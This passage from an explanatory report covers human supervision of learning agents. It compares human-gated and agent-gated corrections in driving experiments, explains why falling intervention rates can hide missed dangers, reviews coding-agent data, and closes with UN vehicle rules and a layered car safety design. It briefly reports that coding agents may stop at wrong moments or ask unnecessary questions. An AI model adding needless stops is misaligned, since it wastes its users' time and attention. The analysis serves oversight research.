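The human expert succeeded in 95% of drives. The new method's lead of 30 percentage points is large compared with the variation between training runs, which had standard deviations of 4 to 8 points for the three best methods. Proxy Value Propagation also lets the supervisor decide when to step in, but it did no better than ThriftyDAgger. The new method's lead therefore probably comes from how much the agent learns from each correction, and it does not show that supervisors should decide when to step in.

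HACO's poor result is partly due to the short training. In the original HACO paper, the agent reached 83% after 30,000 steps, and the person drove 28% of those steps, compared with 63% here. The supervisors also differed, and HACO's results had already varied a good deal with the style of supervision.

The table counts only the steps that the person drove. With the three human-gated methods, the person also had to watch the rest, so each run required 10,000 steps of attention. ThriftyDAgger's helper attended for only 3,200 steps, and its agent still did about as well as the one trained with Proxy Value Propagation. With 10,000 steps of attention, ThriftyDAgger could have trained for about 31,000 steps at the same rate of requests.

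Cai and colleagues did count watching as attention in their experiment on AIM, the method that learns from corrections when to ask. The same two methods also finished close together there, after 2,000 steps of attention each. So letting the agent decide saved two-thirds of the person's attention in the experiment with real people but none in the AIM experiment. The experiment with real people is the better guide to human effort, because the AIM experiment used a trained policy as the expert. Still, one such comparison isn't enough to establish how much attention agent-gating saves.

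Neither count measures hours of sustained supervision. A whole training run with Predictive Preference Learning took 12 minutes, which is too short to show whether a supervisor could stay attentive for a working day.

The table also omits the number of crashes during training. Cai and colleagues plot the safety cost during training for their own method but not for the others. ThriftyDAgger's agent drove 6,800 steps without requiring anyone to watch. The table would look the same if that agent had crashed ten times in those steps and the agent trained with Proxy Value Propagation had crashed only twice.

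Missed dangers are even harder to count, because many of them pass without a crash. To evaluate AIM, Cai and colleagues called a state safety-critical if the expert steered or braked hard there, and measured how often the agent's action differed from the expert's in such states. After about 5,000 steps, AIM's agent differed from the expert about as rarely as an agent trained with Proxy Value Propagation, which needs constant watching. The result is encouraging, but the researchers measured whether the agent would have acted like the expert, not whether it asked for help when it would have acted differently. Their measure also leaves out every danger a good driver avoids by braking gently and early.

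### Why fewer interventions can mean more crashes

Researchers often report a falling intervention rate as a sign that an agent is becoming safer, but the rate can also fall because the supervisor is missing dangers. Suppose a supervisor steps in ten times in 100 hours of driving, and no crashes happen. After more training, the supervisor steps in only twice in 100 hours, an 80% drop. If the agent now gets into danger only twice, it has become safer. But if it gets into danger four times and the supervisor, who has begun to trust it, notices only two, crashes have risen from none to two.

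A designer can also lower the intervention rate by raising the agent's threshold for asking for help or by choosing easier roads. *Physical AI* says that fewer interventions may cut costs, but that withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe. To interpret an intervention rate, we therefore need to know how many dangers occurred and how many nobody caught.

With UniIntervene++, the learned program that chooses when to help a robot arm, people controlled the arm in 0.77% of steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL. Lin and colleagues report that the arm had help from either a person or a program in 56% of steps, so it received about as much help as with HIL-SERL, but programs provided nearly all of it.

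This reduces human effort, though by less than the 0.77% suggests. Training the arm to transfer a ring took 131 minutes, and a person controlled it for only 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds, but someone had to be ready to step in throughout. The person took over mainly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states, so the programs handled the routine corrections and the person handled the rare dangerous ones. In a car, a supervisor is most likely to be looking elsewhere when such a rare emergency occurs.

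Lin and colleagues also tested the ring-transfer policy without human help at several points in training. Its success rate rose from 0% to 88%, while its share of control during training rose from 36% to 91%. Such tests are much better evidence of progress than the intervention rate, because no human can step in during them. However, they measure success rather than safety, and a partly trained driving policy should be tested this way in a simulator.

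### Coding agents that ask and users who interrupt

Much larger records of people and agents interrupting each other come from software development. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and edits software, can stop to ask the user a question, and the user can interrupt it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on 500,000 sessions, on the most complex tasks the agent asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often as it does on the simplest tasks.

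*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, found the opposite. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and it asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2%. The two studies used different samples, and Anthropic's comparison applies most clearly to complex tasks, so both results may be right. Neither study shows which questions and interruptions were necessary. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

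Most of these stops have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's data, 35% of the agent's stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and 11% sought approval before an action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. (Claude, the language model behind the agent, sorted the stops into these categories, so the figures depend on its judgement.)

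Intervention rates are also hard to interpret because a low rate can accompany very close supervision. In these data, new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Over the same range of experience, the share of sessions in which users let the agent act without approving each step rose from about 20% to over 40%. A user who approves every action can reject a mistake before the agent makes it, and so has little reason to interrupt. Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the fall more convincing evidence of improvement than it would be alone.

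Users can also correct code after the agent has written it. *SWE-chat* found that users objected to the agent's response after about 46% of prompts. A programmer who corrects an agent late usually loses some time, but a driver who intervenes late may crash.

### When several agents need the same person

Letting the agent ask for help saves a person's time only if they can do something useful between requests, such as helping other agents. The agents' requests then compete for that person's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents that share one person.

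In their main example, each agent handles a purchase for a manager and lacks one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can search old records for this information or do work that does not require it. It can also send the manager a question and carry on while it waits. The manager is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period. Unfinished tasks cost a fixed amount per period, and searches, questions and answers have their own costs.

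When an agent should ask for help depends on what else it has to do as well as on how uncertain it is. Suppose the manager is available half the time, and one search of the records has a 50% chance of settling the matter. A period of delay, a question and an answer each carry a penalty of 1, and a search carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent with no other work should search first and ask only if the search fails. An agent with one period of other work should ask at once. If the manager is available to answer, the agent can do that work, and otherwise it searches. The manager has a 75% chance of having to answer the second agent, compared with 50% for the first, even though both are equally uncertain.

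Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well agents use human attention. They find the same effect when agents can withdraw a question they have since answered themselves. These agents ask earlier and may take up more of the manager's time, but the total cost falls because they finish sooner.

The order of answers matters too. Suppose the manager is always available, and three agents are waiting:

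| Purchase | Cost per period of delay | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first because it is more urgent. The expected total cost is then 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B first. When C joins them, the manager should answer B first, because the expected total cost is then 7.36, compared with 7.65 for answering A first. A's agent can search in the meantime and will probably find its own answer, which leaves the manager free for C. The best order of A and B changes even though neither request has changed, so a score calculated for each request separately cannot always give the right order.

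Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the person, and adds up these delays when choosing what to do. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy and 18% to 31% lower than those of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. Its advantage over a policy in which agents ignored each other grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. However, the method needs good estimates of how often the person is available. When the estimate was 20 percentage points too low, the cost was about 10% above the optimum in the worst case.

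The method does not apply directly to driving. In the model, every answer is correct and each period of waiting carries the same penalty. For a moving car, waiting does almost no harm until the car no longer has room to stop, and then it may kill someone. A car 200 m from an obstacle should get an answer before one that has stopped safely behind a van, even if the second car's passenger is in a hurry.

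The average wait for help also grows faster than the number of cars. Suppose each car asks for help once an hour at a random time, and each answer takes two minutes. With ten cars per helper, the helper is busy a third of the time and a request waits 30 seconds on average. With twenty cars, the average wait is two minutes, four times as long. Even in 30 seconds, a car at 20 m/s covers 600 m. More requests can also make each answer less reliable. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites earlier research linking frequent confirmation prompts to alarm fatigue and excessive trust in automation.

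### Drivers, handovers and remote staff

Vehicles already on the road use both arrangements. A driver using assisted steering and cruise control supervises and must watch the road throughout. Other cars drive themselves under certain conditions and signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. UN Regulation No. 157 covers one such system, automated lane keeping. A driverless robotaxi may instead request advice from remote staff, for example on whether to go round a parked lorry.

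A driver who is asked to take over may not be ready. Feng describes a car approaching roadworks that asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready." That answer may mean that the driver understands the situation, or only that they are willing to cooperate or trust the car. The car could ask which lane is open, but this takes time and may distract the driver from the manoeuvre. If the question and answer take three seconds, they leave only seven of the ten seconds' notice that one of the reviews mentioned earlier considered adequate.

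Feng argues that a car should choose its questions and movements together. It has to work out how long it can wait, and what it will do if the answer is unclear or never comes. For example, suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s requests a handover 200 m from a stopped vehicle. If it holds its speed, full braking must begin after 8.3 seconds. If it first slows to 10 m/s at a gentle 3 m/s², the driver has 17.5 seconds before full braking must begin. Slowing down early more than doubles the driver's time to respond, and has little downside if the driver turns out to be ready.

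In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the new regulation as UN No. 185. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, monitor the vehicles in use and record safety-relevant data. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* notes that the rules do not cover assisted driving. A UN official told AFP that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but WAM reported that they would do so in about a month.

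These requirements cover how well the vehicle drives and what happens in use, which is more informative than a low number of takeovers. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so they still apply to automated vehicles, including those without driver controls. Nobody on board a vehicle without driver controls can take over, so it must reach a safe state by itself, even if it can ask for advice.

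Remote advice needs far fewer people than constant supervision. The Korea Herald cites an International Energy Agency report that private robotaxi fleets in China and the US reached a combined 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each vehicle asked for help once an hour and each request took two minutes, the requests would occupy 267 people on average, compared with 8,000 if every car had its own supervisor. But many requests may come at the same time. If a power cut switched off a city's traffic lights and 500 cars asked for help together, at least 233 would have to wait even if all 267 people were free. A company therefore has to plan for the busiest minutes as well as the average, and make sure that waiting cars don't block ambulances.

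### A layered design for the car

The car can combine these mechanisms so that each protects against some failures of the others. Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s toward a stopped vehicle and a helper needs 5 seconds to respond.

| Layer | When it acts | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for help | 175 m from the vehicle | Situations the agent recognises as too difficult | Mistakes the agent is confident about |
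| Gentle braking if no answer comes | 75 m | A slow, busy or absent helper | Dangers for which the agent made no request |
| Shield with its own sensors | 38 m at the latest | Confident mistakes and bad advice | Obstacles it does not detect and dangers outside its model |
| Supervisor during training | At any time | Dangers that nobody wrote down | Those the supervisor misses or notices too late |

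The request at 175 m gives the helper 5 seconds before the car reaches 75 m. If the helper hasn't answered by then, the car brakes at 3 m/s² and stops 8.3 m short of the vehicle. If the agent has never encountered a stopped vehicle and is confident that it can keep going, it makes no request and this gentle braking never starts. The shield then brakes fully from 38 m, and the car stops 4.7 m short. That margin allows for small sensor errors and a short delay, but not for the wet road in the earlier example, where the car needs 40 m to stop, so the shield's model has to include the worst road surface the car may drive on.

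Even with these safeguards, a supervisor has to watch during training, because that is when the agent is most likely to enter unforeseen situations. For example, an oil spill or a police officer directing traffic may be missing from both the shield's model and the agent's experience. The shield makes the supervisor's job easier, as automatic braking does for a driver, but a supervisor who expects the shield to intervene may watch less closely.

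The designer must also decide which layer has priority. Giving priority to the hardest braking command is right when a stopped vehicle is ahead, but it would prevent a supervisor from accelerating out of the path of a lorry approaching from the side. If the supervisor always has priority, pressing the accelerator by mistake could override the shield. A reasonable compromise is to let the shield block acceleration toward an obstacle it detects and leave the supervisor free to do anything else, though the supervisor then cannot correct the shield when it brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

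Several layers are much less useful if they fail for the same reason. Suppose the request, the shield and the supervisor each miss one danger in ten. If their failures were independent, all three would miss one danger in 1,000. But suppose the agent and the shield share a camera, and half of the dangers each one misses are obstacles that the camera fails to detect for both. All three layers would then miss about one danger in 190. Giving the shield different sensors avoids some of these shared failures, which is one reason to leave a manufacturer's automatic braking switched on, as Uber eventually did after the crash in Tempe.

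Some dangers can still get through every layer. If the agent's and the shield's sensors both register an overturned trailer as open road, the agent does not ask for help and the shield does not brake. The car then crashes if the supervisor is looking away, or has left because training is over. In the earlier example, where a slower car cuts in 6 m ahead, unless the agent has already slowed down, no layer prevents the crash, even if every sensor works and the supervisor is alert.
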